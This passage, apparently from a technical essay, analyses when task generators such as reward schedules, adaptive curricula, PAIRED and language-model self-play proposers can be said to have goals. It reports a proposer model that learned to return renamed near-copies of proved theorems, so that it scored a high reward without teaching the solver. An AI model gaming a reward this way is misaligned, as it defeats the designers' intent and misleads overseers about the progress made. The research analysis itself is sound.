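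Announcing a change before it has any effects could distinguish an author who anticipates consequences from a process that only responds to past results. If next year's test will have twice as many word problems, an author who is told this can add some to the book now. Schools that choose books only by last year's marks will keep ordering the same one until pupils have sat the new test. A creation process can therefore adapt to consequences without anticipating them. The causal test accepts both kinds of process.

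Okasha also requires *unity of purpose*. On his account, an organism is agent-like when its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its own fitness. Some plants fail to make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, which plants inherit through the seed. Male sterility helps those genes spread, so it makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson objects that we call people agents even though they also have conflicting aims, so unity must be a matter of degree.

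If a committee writes a syllabus and one member wants practice for the exam, another wants puzzles and a third wants to keep her favourite chapter, no single goal will predict the contents well. A single goal can still describe a syllabus with one odd chapter, but if each chapter serves a different member's goal, it is more accurate to attribute goals to the members than to the syllabus.

### Three reward schedules

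Reward schedules can be as fixed as books. The following comparisons apply the criteria with invented numbers, because the papers that propose the criteria don't analyse such schedules.

A *fixed-ratio* schedule gives the pupil a point after every tenth response. Under the device account, this rule is enough to predict every reward, with no further bits needed. For the agent account, suppose the goal is to keep the pupil working while giving out few points, and that a point anywhere from the eighth to the fifteenth response after the previous point would serve this goal equally well. Each reward then has eight possible positions, so specifying it takes three more bits, or 300 bits after 100 rewards.

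The author probably chose the number ten once and then stuck to it. If so, the two accounts are about the same length. But the goal then explains only one choice of schedule, so there is hardly anything to compress.

On a *variable-ratio* schedule, the number of responses between points varies unpredictably around an average. In the simplest version, each response earns a point with probability 1/10. The most efficient code for recording which responses earn points needs an average of about 0.47 bits per response, or 469 bits for a thousand responses, and knowing the author's goal doesn't reduce this. The goal may explain why the author used chance. A pupil on the fixed schedule knows that her next nine answers after each point will earn nothing, so she may take a break, whereas on the variable schedule any answer could earn a point. But the owner of a slot machine, whose goal is to take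 the player's money, could choose the variable schedule for the same reason.

The last schedule pays a bonus that fades as the pupil improves. For each right answer she gets $10(1-s)$ points, where $s$ is the share of her last twenty answers that were right. It looks more like the work of an agent, since it seems to withdraw help as she needs it less. But the formula is short and predicts every payment exactly. It also stays the same whatever effect it has on her, and the effect may be bad:

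| Share of answers right | Points per right answer | Average points per question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If she keeps to a steady success rate and cares only about points, she should get half the questions wrong. The author presumably didn't want this and would have changed the formula if he had noticed. We therefore can't infer an author's goal just from what the schedule encourages.

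### Different rewards, same best policy

Designers of learning programs often add bonuses to guide a program towards rewards it would take a long time to find by itself, a practice called *shaping*. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses designers can add without changing the best policy.

Their method gives each situation, or *state*, a number $\Phi$, called its *potential*. When the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its usual reward plus a bonus

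$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer can choose any potentials, because they cancel when we add up the bonuses along a path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the program started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

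Suppose a program can take an easy test now for 6 points, or practise for one round and then take a hard test for 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, practising is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points, so it is the better choice. Three designers give the practice state different potentials and leave the others at zero:

| Potential of practice | Points for starting practice | Points on the hard test | Value of practising | Value of the easy test |
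|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| −5 | −4.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The second designer seems to like practice and the third seems to dislike it, yet the three schedules have the same best policy. An observer can't tell from the reward for practice whether the designer valued practice for its own sake, rewarded it to lead the learner toward something else, or didn't care about it.

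Other bonuses can change what the program should do. Suppose it gets 4.5 points for starting practice, the hard test is still worth the full 10, and going back to the start loses no points. Practising and then taking the test is worth 13.5 points, but going back and forth between the start and practice forever is worth about 23.7. With the potential of 5, going back loses 5 points, which cancels the 4.5 after discounting. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the theorem this way: without discounting, the bonuses around any loop have to add up to zero.

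Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a bonus of this form is the only change that preserves the best policies whatever the rest of the environment is like. Other changes may preserve them in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that do. It also discusses earlier studies, which found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the rewards. This can separate rewards that led to the same behaviour only because of how the first task was set up. It helps less with bonuses based on potentials, because these cancel in any environment where they stay attached to the same moves.

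An observer may learn nothing about the bonus even from the learner's mistakes. Many learning programs keep *Q-values*, estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a program whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. For a broad class of policies, the two programs behave identically throughout learning. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the rewards' author rewarded progress or the learner's author set higher initial Q-values for certain states.

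### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers make mistakes. In its example, Alice builds a robot called Rob and expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. Rob then encounters lava, for which the reward has no sensible value, and may drive straight into it if it follows the reward literally.

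Rob should treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the places she had in mind, because they contained no lava, so leaving lava out of the reward doesn't show that she is indifferent to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where we interpret a remark by considering what else the speaker could have said.

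In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features of Rob's path $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of features, $w^*$ the weights that represent what Alice wants, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes down, and $\tilde M$ the training environment she has in mind. The likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

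We imagine Rob following the written reward $\tilde w$ in the training environment and score his behaviour by the true reward $w^*$. The better the score, the more likely Alice was to write $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ sets how good a designer we assume she is. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over what she wants.

We can try this on the exercise book, with invented values and only two rules that the author might write: a point for every right answer or a point for every finished page. She has in mind pupils who work through the pages in order. With $\beta = 5$ and equal priors for three possible goals, finding the right-answer rule inside the cover gives:

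| What the author wants | Value of the right-answer rule | Value of the finished-page rule | Chance of writing the right-answer rule | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 97% | 49% |
| Skill, above all at hard sums | 0.9 | 0.2 | 97% | 49% |
| Finished pages | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5% | 2% |

The first two goals remain tied because, in the book, they require the same work. If a school copies the exercises and the rule onto a tablet that lets pupils pick their own sums, the goals no longer require the same work. A pupil who wants points will pick easy sums, and we can't tell from the rule how much the author would mind.

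The calculation is much harder for a robot, because Rob has to consider every reward Alice could have written and plan a route for each to turn the likelihood into a probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first samples a limited number of possible rewards. In the second, Rob works out how he would behave in training under the written reward, pretends he has seen $\beta$ demonstrations of this behaviour, and infers a reward from them.

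Rob also has to take his uncertainty into account when he acts. The researchers have him draw several possible reward functions from the posterior, score each step of a path by the lowest value any of them assigns to it, and choose the path with the highest total. If he maximised the average reward over the posterior instead, he would behave as though he were sure of that average.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

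In the harder experiments, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and no direct sign of which squares were lava. The written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the experimenters fitted a reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were close to those of the simpler tests. Every method did worse when they first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

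These tests support the reasoning about unfamiliar terrain, but they provide little evidence about how people design rewards, because no human designer took part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave studies with human designers to future work. They also point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest that it ask the designer. A tutoring program that used the same method might avoid every new kind of exercise.

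### Was there a designer?

In the simpler Lavaland tests, the experimenters chose the written reward at random. The robot still calculated which goal its designer probably had, because every hypothesis in the model includes a designer who has a goal and tends to write rewards that serve it.

Later work keeps this assumption. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer implicitly knows the true reward and approximately solves the problem of writing a good one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward as the designer's preferences over outcomes and the written reward as an approximation to it. The assumption is reasonable for an engineer's robot but less safe for a point system of unknown origin, which may be a default setting that no one thought about.

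To ask whether there was a purpose, we have to add a rival device hypothesis. It must state how likely the written reward is if nobody chose it for its effects. None of these papers makes the comparison, but Bayes' rule gives its form:

$$\frac{P(\text{designer} \mid \tilde w)}{P(\text{device} \mid \tilde w)} = \frac{P(\text{designer})}{P(\text{device})} \times \frac{\sum_{w^*} P(w^*)\,P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)}{P(\tilde w \mid \text{device})}.$$

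For the right-answer rule, the sum is the average of 97%, 97% and 5%, or about 66%. If the device picks one of the two rules at random, as in the original likelihood when $\beta = 0$, it picks this one with probability 50%, and the evidence favours a designer by only 1.3 to one. If the software always comes with the right-answer rule, that probability is 100%, and the evidence favours the device by 1.5 to one. A single sensible rule is therefore almost no evidence that somebody chose it for its effects.

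Several rules written for different settings are more informative. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot treats these as independent evidence of one true reward. This method also aims to find the goal, but the same evidence bears on whether there is one. Suppose an observer finds rules for five settings and knows of two possible rules in each, with the same values as before, but the rule that is better for skill isn't always the same one. If all five rules are the better ones for skill, the odds are about 18 to one for a designer over a device that picks at random. Finding different rules in two settings is enough to rule out a default that never changes.

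These odds depend on which devices the observer considers. A company might try both rules in every setting for a month and keep whichever led to higher marks. It would probably end up with the same five rules without understanding why any of them worked. The observer could distinguish this company from a designer who understands how pupils learn by describing a sixth setting to both and asking each for a rule before any rule has been tried on pupils there.

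## Curricula that respond to the learner

A staircase responds to the pupil, unlike an exercise book, so an observer has more behaviour to compare with a goal. The papers that propose the criteria don't apply them to curricula, so the calculations and interventions below are new applications, and their figures are invented. Any real experiment is identified by the people or paper behind it.

### Counting bits for a staircase

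Suppose a staircase has two tasks, and sets the hard one after a pass and the easy one after a failure. An observer watches 20 rounds, ten after passes and ten after failures, and considers four goals with equal weights. One goal is to keep the pupil at the edge of what she can do. In every round, the staircase sets the task that this goal calls for.

In the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, "after a pass" and "after a failure" are two contexts, and the device account has to learn the response to each. A context that comes up ten times and always gets the same task contributes a factor of 1/11, so the device likelihood is 1/121. On the agent side, naming one goal out of four contributes 1/4, and not knowing the error rate contributes 1/21 over 20 faultless rounds. Counting only the goal that fits best, the agent likelihood is 1/84, and the probability that the staircase is an agent is

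$$\frac{1/84}{1/84 + 1/121} = \frac{121}{205} \approx 0.59.$$

The observer started at one half, so she has learned almost nothing. The result moves a great deal, though, if she considers more goals or if the generator distinguishes more situations:

| Contexts | Rounds | Goals considered | Device likelihood | Agent likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 1/121 | 1/84 | 59% agent |
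| 2 | 20 | 1,000 | 1/121 | 1/21,000 | 0.6% agent |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 1/1,679,616 | 1/164 | agent by about 10,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 40 | 1,000 | 1/1,679,616 | 1/41,000 | agent by 41 to 1 |

If the observer considers a thousand possible goals, she needs ten bits just to specify one, while the device account reproduces the whole record in seven. The staircase's behavior hasn't changed, but an observer who considers a thousand goals will find one that fits almost any simple rule, so she learns less from a good fit.

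There are eight contexts if the choice also depends on whether the pupil answered quickly and whether she has practised carrying that week. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, and the observer sees each one five times. Under the device account, the observer now has to learn eight responses, each contributing a factor of 1/6. Under the agent account, there is still only one goal, from which the observer can work out the right task in all eight contexts. The mouse that found cheese at ten junctions looked like an agent for the same reason.

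Part of that lead of 10,000 to 1 arises because the formulas give an agent one unknown error rate for the whole record, but give a device separate unknown probabilities in every context. We can put the two on equal terms by listing every fixed rule, weighting the rules equally, and giving each a single error rate. The factor for the error rate then cancels, and the odds depend only on the numbers of goals and rules, so a goal gives a shorter description only if there are far fewer plausible goals than possible rules. Two contexts with two tasks allow four rules, so with four goals the odds stay even however long the observer watches. Under the original formulas, they would reach 63 to 1 for an agent after 1,000 rounds, although the rule still fits in one sentence. Eight contexts allow 256 rules, so the odds favor an agent by 64 to 1 if there are four goals, but favor a device by about 4 to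 1 if there are a thousand.

Suppose the sampler sets five easy and five hard problems in each of the two contexts, and each of the four goals fits half its choices. The original formulas then favour an agent by about two to one, more than they did for the staircase. But as with the triangle's random moves, neither account is shorter than a plain list. Listing 20 choices between two tasks takes 20 bits, while the agent account takes 21.9 and the device account 22.9. The agent account is shorter than the device account only because it has one rate to fit instead of two.

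Even with the eight-context record, we can't tell a teacher from a table of its answers. We have to change what the tasks do to tell them apart.

### Making hard tasks stop teaching

Suppose the pupil uses a tablet that shows a worked solution after each hard problem, and she learns a lot from these solutions. Then someone removes the solutions. She can still attempt hard problems and sometimes gets one right, but practising them no longer raises her final skill.

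The causal graph needs three object-level variables: the learner's last result, the next task and her final skill. An edge runs from the result to the task, since the generator can use the result, and another runs from the task to her skill. Each variable has a mechanism. The result's mechanism is how likely she is to pass, the task's mechanism is the generator's rule, and the skill's mechanism is what each task teaches. Removing the solutions changes the skill's mechanism. If the generator's rule changes in response, the graph has an edge from the skill's mechanism to the rule.

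As with the mouse, the answer depends on the time scale. We therefore treat each school year as one episode, and if a generator learns, we inspect its rule only after it has finished adjusting.

The staircase's tasks may change a lot. Suppose the pupil passes 90% of easy problems. If hard problems teach, she comes to pass 80% of them, and if they don't, she stays at 20%. A staircase sets a hard problem after each pass, so the long-run share of hard problems, $h$, equals the share of problems she passes:

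$$h = 0.8h + 0.9(1-h) \;\Rightarrow\; h \approx 0.82, \qquad h = 0.2h + 0.9(1-h) \;\Rightarrow\; h \approx 0.53.$$

The staircase sets a hard problem after every pass in both years. Its rule stayed the same, and the change affected the tasks through the pupil's results. An observer who counted only hard problems might conclude that the staircase had noticed the change and adapted to it.

The teacher's rule for choosing problems changes when their effect on the pupil's final mark changes. Suppose each hard problem used to add three points to the mark and each easy one added one, so the teacher set hard problems. Now hard problems add nothing, so it sets easy ones.

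| Generator | Hard problems while they teach | Hard problems after they stop teaching | Does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 50% | 50% | no |
| Staircase | 82% | 53% | no |
| Teacher | 100% | 0% | yes |

The teacher's edge is also terminal in the sense of Kenton and colleagues. Final skill has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut on that side. To check the other condition, suppose the pupil ignores the tablet and gets all her practice from an aunt. Her skill may still rise or fall with the aunt's lessons, but the choice of task no longer affects it, so the teacher has no reason to change its rule. Their algorithm therefore labels the task as a decision and final skill as its utility. It finds no decision in the staircase unless we include the designer, who might have written a different promotion rule if he had known about the missing solutions.

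In this experiment, a generator that only chooses tasks so that the pupil passes half of them can look like a teacher. If removing the solutions also lowers the pupil's pass rate, the generator will change the tasks it sets in response. The experimenter therefore has to change what the tasks teach while keeping the pass rates the same. This precaution matters because several recent task generators are rewarded based on a learner's success rate.

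### From random mazes to regret

Roboticists often train a program in simulation by randomising the details of each practice environment, a method called *domain randomisation*. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used it as a baseline in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, where they trained programs to navigate mazes. The positions of the goal, the obstacles and the learner were uniformly random. This is the same process as the sampler. A one-line rule describes it completely, and no fact about the learner changes that rule. Its designers' goal shows mostly in the range of environments they allow.

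*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) gives the teacher a much more ambitious aim, which is to get the student to succeed at a final task in as few training steps as possible. Formally, the teacher faces a decision problem in which the student's internal state is hidden, the action is the choice of task, and the reward is the change in the student's score since it last practised that task. These changes add up to the sum of the final scores on all tasks.

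The paper doesn't solve that decision problem, because learning a good solution would take many training runs and the student has only one. It uses simple heuristics instead. The most basic keeps a running average $Q$ for each task $a$,

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = \alpha r_t + (1-\alpha)\,Q_t(a),$$

where $r_t$ is the latest change in score and $\alpha$ sets how quickly old changes fade. The program usually picks the task with the largest average, ignoring its sign, and sometimes picks at random. This rule is about as short as a statement of the goal, so description length gives little support to either account.

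The causal test is more informative. If hard tasks stop teaching, the pupil's scores on them level off, the average gains shrink towards zero and the program switches to other tasks. So it responds to what tasks teach, as long as we treat each choice as an episode and the earlier ones as experience. But suppose the aunt starts giving lessons in borrowing. The pupil's borrowing scores climb, so the average gain for borrowing rises and the program sets more of it, even if its own borrowing problems teach her nothing. A teacher that aimed to maximize her final skill would leave borrowing to the aunt. The heuristic fails the second condition for a terminal edge from final skill, because it still follows her progress when its tasks don't affect that progress. It passes if the model's utility is the progress it records on the task it chose. The experiment supports that goal, which differs from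 the one in the paper.

Some of the heuristics still beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum when training a network to add numbers of up to nine digits. When the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. In a series of five Minecraft mazes, a learner that practised only the last maze made no progress, and the automatic curriculum did about as well as a hand-made one. Each result comes from three runs.

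Dennis and colleagues went further and trained the generator itself. Their method, PAIRED, uses three learning programs. The *protagonist* is the one they want to train. The generator builds a maze, and the protagonist and a second solver, the *antagonist*, both attempt it. The generator's reward is the *regret*,

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is the reward each solver collects in the maze. The antagonist earns the regret too, and the protagonist earns its negative.

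The subtraction solves a problem with an earlier method, *minimax* training, in which the generator earns more the worse the learner does. A minimax generator can win by walling off the goal. Some invented scores show why this doesn't pay under regret:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route that both find | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
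| Slightly longer route that only the antagonist finds | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Very long route that only the antagonist finds | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A minimax generator gets the same reward for each of the three mazes on which the protagonist scores zero. A generator rewarded for regret gets the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, provided quick solutions score more than slow ones. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the regret disappears and the generator has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the players reach an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist together respond as well as possible, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training may not reach one.

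The mazes grew more complex as training went on, and the protagonists solved unfamiliar mazes more often than agents trained with minimax or domain randomisation. On a hand-made labyrinth, they succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and none after domain randomisation. On another hard maze, they succeeded in 18% of trials, and the other agents never did. In a second experiment, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the minimax generator could push at full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero.

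The PAIRED generator, taken together with its training, passes the causal test. If the protagonist became good at corridors and bad at open rooms, the regret from each kind of maze would change and training would produce a different generator. If mazes had no effect on regret, training would have no basis for selecting one generator over another. The terminal edge starts at regret, however, and regret can be high even when the protagonist isn't learning. Suppose the protagonist can no longer learn anything from long corridors, while the antagonist still gets through them. Regret on those mazes stays high, so training keeps rewarding the generator for building them, whereas a teacher would try something else. Dennis and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but the result follows from the reward they chose. Under normal conditions, the protagonist does learn from mazes just beyond its ability,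 so maximizing regret and teaching lead to much the same curriculum, which is presumably why the method works.

### Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. A *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* attempts them, and both learn from the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model in both roles. Each task involves a short program, an input and an output, and the solver must infer one of the three from information about the others. Running the code shows whether the answer is correct.

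The paper defines the proposer's reward in principle as the improvement to expect from training on the task. The reward it uses in practice depends only on the solver's success rate $s$ over several attempts:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues' formula rewards the proposer most for tasks that are almost impossible for the solver, although they say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right four times earns 0.5.

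If hard tasks stopped teaching the solver anything but it still got one attempt in eight right, the reward would stay at 0.875 and training would not push the proposer towards other tasks. The terminal edge therefore starts at the success rate. The reward even somewhat favours tasks that teach nothing, because tasks that teach soon become easy and earn less. In ordinary training this may not matter much, since the solver often learns from hard tasks that it can occasionally do. But when the tasks it rarely gets right are not the ones it learns most from, "it proposes tasks that the solver rarely gets right" makes better predictions than "it proposes tasks that maximise learning progress", which describes what the designers hoped for.

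*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate models, a Challenger and a Solver, that start as copies of the same base model. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the Challenger's reward is based on the Solver's uncertainty, minus a penalty for repetition. A Challenger could therefore receive high rewards for questions about which the Solver always remains uncertain. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) returns to using one model in two roles. Its Proposer turns chains of facts into questions and receives a reward for those on the boundary of what the Solver can answer. The causal test gives much the same result for all of these systems. Training adapts the proposer to a measure of difficulty, and it adapts the proposer to the Solver's learning only if that measure tracks learning.

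*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes Language Self-Play, a system that sets up task generation as a minimax game. A proposer whose reward rises as the solver does worse has the same incentive to set impossible tasks as the builder of sealed mazes, unless something else in the system rules them out.

Learners improve under these systems. Huang and colleagues report that the average general-domain score of one eight-billion-parameter model rose by 3.81 points after three iterations of R-Zero. But the solver trains on verified or agreed answers throughout, so it might have improved nearly as much with a proposer that had no goal.

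*CompassPlay* (2026) compares several ways of training the same seven-billion-parameter model on programming tasks it makes itself. In one of them, the solver earns a reward for its answers, but the proposer earns nothing for its tasks.

| Training | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Reward for the solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Plus the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
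| Plus a reward for the effect on the solver | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for proposing. The difficulty reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The solver-only row comes from one run and the two rows below it from three runs each, which is too few for small differences to mean much.

The last row of the table uses a reward that comes closer to teaching. Training a network means nudging its parameters along a *gradient*, the direction that reduces its error fastest. *CompassPlay* asks how far one such nudge on a proposed task would also reduce the error on a set of reference problems. If $g$ is the gradient for the task, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the reference problems and $\eta$ a small step size, the reduction is approximately

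$$\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote the inner product. This product also grows when $g$ is simply long, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Two tasks with the same success rate can now earn different rewards. In the coding experiment, the reference problems were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw.

If training on hard tasks stopped moving the solver in a useful direction, their cosines would fall and training would move the proposer away from them. This generator, together with its training, therefore responds to the intervention as a teacher should, though imperfectly. The cosine is calculated as if the solver copied a correct solution, but the real solver learns by trial and reward, so a task could stop helping the solver learn in practice and still score well.

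A second experiment in the same paper shows that a proposer can earn a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof served as the reference. The proposer learned to return the same theorem with the names changed, and by iteration 75, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies. A near-copy has almost the same gradient as the original, so the cosine is close to its maximum even though the solver can already do the problem.

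An observer who attributed the goal "match the reference gradient" could have predicted this, but one who attributed the goal "teach the solver to prove new theorems" would not have. After the researchers multiplied the reward by a factor for novelty, the copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. With this change, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems over the 150 iterations, against 2,010 with a plain difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had one run. As with the fading bonus, we learn something about the designers from what they changed after seeing the result.

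SOAR comes closer still to teaching because it rewards the proposer for the solver's measured improvement, whatever the difficulty of the problems. *CompassPlay* reports a reimplementation in which each step required 16 short training runs and produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems. After 20 steps and 109 GPU-hours, the solver's coding accuracy was 42.2%, below where it had started. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, in a paper testing a rival method, so it is weak evidence of how good SOAR can be. It does show that a proposer rewarded for the solver's improvement can still teach badly.

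### When the generator's training stops

The causal test has so far treated each trained generator together with the process that trains it. On its own, a frozen generator generally fails, but what training leaves behind varies a good deal between these systems:

| Generator | What its training adapts it to | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | nothing | the same sampler |
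| Teacher-student heuristics | recorded progress | one task, or a fixed distribution over tasks |
| PAIRED | regret | a sampler of mazes |
| Absolute Zero | a low but non-zero success rate | a fixed proposer, if the solver stops training too |
| R-Zero | the Solver's uncertainty | a fixed writer of questions |
| Gradient alignment | the match with reference problems | a fixed proposer, which may still get new theorems to start from |

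The verdict on domain randomisation doesn't change, because the randomiser was never trained. The teacher-student heuristics have no separate training phase, since their learning about the student is the curriculum. If someone freezes the running averages, the program keeps making choices based on their last values.

PAIRED changes most sharply when its generator is frozen. While building a maze, the generator receives only the maze so far, the step number and some random numbers, with no information about the protagonist. It responds to the learner only through training, so once frozen it samples from a fixed distribution of unusually good mazes, whatever the protagonist does.

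Description length may still favour describing the generator by a goal, as it did for the Go network, since "mazes that this antagonist solves and this protagonist doesn't" is much shorter than a list of the generator's parameters. But "this protagonist" has to mean the protagonist as it was on the last day of training. If the protagonist goes on learning, a generator trying to beat the current version would make harder mazes than this one does. The agent account remains a useful summary of what training produced, but it gets steadily worse for predicting what would help or hinder the current learner.

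In Absolute Zero, the proposer and solver share parameters, so the proposals can keep changing even after an experimenter stops rewarding them. *CompassPlay* did this in its solver-only run, and the proposals kept changing because training the solver also changed the model that wrote them. This isn't adaptation in the causal sense, since the proposals would also drift if the solver trained on problems from another source. An observer who saw the tasks change along with the learner could easily mistake this drift for a curriculum.

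The theorem experiment used separate models for the proposer and the solver, and one version froze the proposer. The frozen proposer still received theorems the solver had proved, so its tasks could change as the solver proved more, although its rule stayed the same. It works like the staircase, with a large network in place of the promotion rule.

Some systems use a trained generator to produce a fixed set of exercises. DARC, as *Learning What to Practice* describes it, trains a questioner to hit explicit difficulty targets and then builds a curriculum offline.

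A frozen generator can also respond to learners in detail. The simulated student in *The Assistance Dilemma* is a language model that never changes, and the paper warns that a tutor may overfit to that student's particular failures. Suppose a kind of hint that worked on the simulated student doesn't help children learn. The finished tutor will still read each child's replies and adapt its wording, but it will keep giving that kind of hint until somebody retrains it.

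Adaptation does not always require training. The language models that Harootonian and colleagues tested had fixed parameters, but they could work out from the map and the student's route what would help. An experimenter could apply the causal test by telling the model that the student always ignores advice about one part of the map. If the model then teaches something else, it has changed its choice because the effects would be different. As with the notice about the cheese, this counts as a new rule only if the statement holds for all trials.

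## What a learner can infer about the source of its tasks

An outside observer can remove the worked solutions, question the designer or read the promotion rule, but the pupil sees only her tasks, answers and points. Knowing whether somebody chose the tasks for a purpose would help her predict what comes next, but she has to infer this from what she sees.

### When the data cannot help

Suppose two programs offer practice at five levels. The maker of one thinks pupils remember more when they can't predict the next problem, so he has it pick each level at random. The maker of the other never thought about the order and left a random-number generator on its default setting. Both programs pick each level with probability 1/5 in every round, whatever the pupil answers.

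Bayes' rule multiplies the pupil's prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs give to her tasks. That ratio is 1 for every sequence of tasks, so the odds never change. If she starts at 9 to 1 in favor of a purpose because her school chose the program, she will still be at 9 to 1 after a million problems, and a classmate who starts at 1 to 9 will stay at 1 to 9. The method of Orseau and colleagues has the same property. If the agent and device mixtures agree on every output, the probability of an agent stays at one half. Only evidence from outside the record, such as an interview with the maker, can bring the two pupils' odds closer together.

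In an earlier example, the staircase and the teacher also set the same four tasks, but would have set different ones later. The two random programs behave the same way after every possible run of answers, so the pupil can't tell them apart even by answering differently.

### Experiments a pupil can run on herself

When two sources differ, the pupil may have to vary her performance to tell them apart. An exercise book that gets one level harder on each page sets the same tasks as a staircase procedure for a pupil who always passes. She can distinguish them by making one deliberate mistake, because the book still goes up a level while the staircase goes down.

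Her mistake shows how the source's outputs depend on her results, but not whether the source would follow a different rule if its tasks had different effects. The staircase's rule already specified what to do after a failure, so her mistake only gave it a different input.

To test the rule itself, she has to change how she learns. What each task teaches is a mechanism variable in the teacher's causal graph, and her way of studying is part of that mechanism. Suppose hard problems come with worked solutions. In some years she reads them and learns a lot, and in others she skips them and learns nothing from hard problems. To keep her results the same, she deliberately gets hard problems wrong in the years when she reads the solutions, so that she always passes 20% of them. She shows her real skill only in the June test. With the figures from the previous section, and enough years of each kind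 for a generator to adjust, she would get these shares of hard problems:

| What the pupil does | Sampler | Staircase | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the solutions | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Skips the solutions | 50% | 53% | 0% |

The teacher changes its rule because it receives the June marks. A generator that aimed at recorded progress would receive the same record in both cases and set the same tasks, so her experiment also separates these two goals.

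She gives up years of practice to run the experiment, and it works only if the generator adapts to her. One pupil's habits would hardly affect a generator that trains on thousands of pupils, and they wouldn't affect one that has stopped training at all. Even if nothing changes, somebody may have chosen the rule for a purpose.

### What selection tells a learner

A learner who can't run experiments can still learn something by noticing which tasks appear. Suppose a program contains 1,000 arithmetic problems. It shows a pupil 14 + 14, 23 + 23 and 37 + 37, with a note that all three belong to the topic of next week's test. The topic might be adding a number to itself, which covers 10 of the problems, or addition in general, which covers those 10 and 90 more.

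If the program picks its examples at random from the topic and may repeat them, each has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow topic and 1/100 under the broad one. The three examples together favour the narrow topic by

$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/100)^3} = 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

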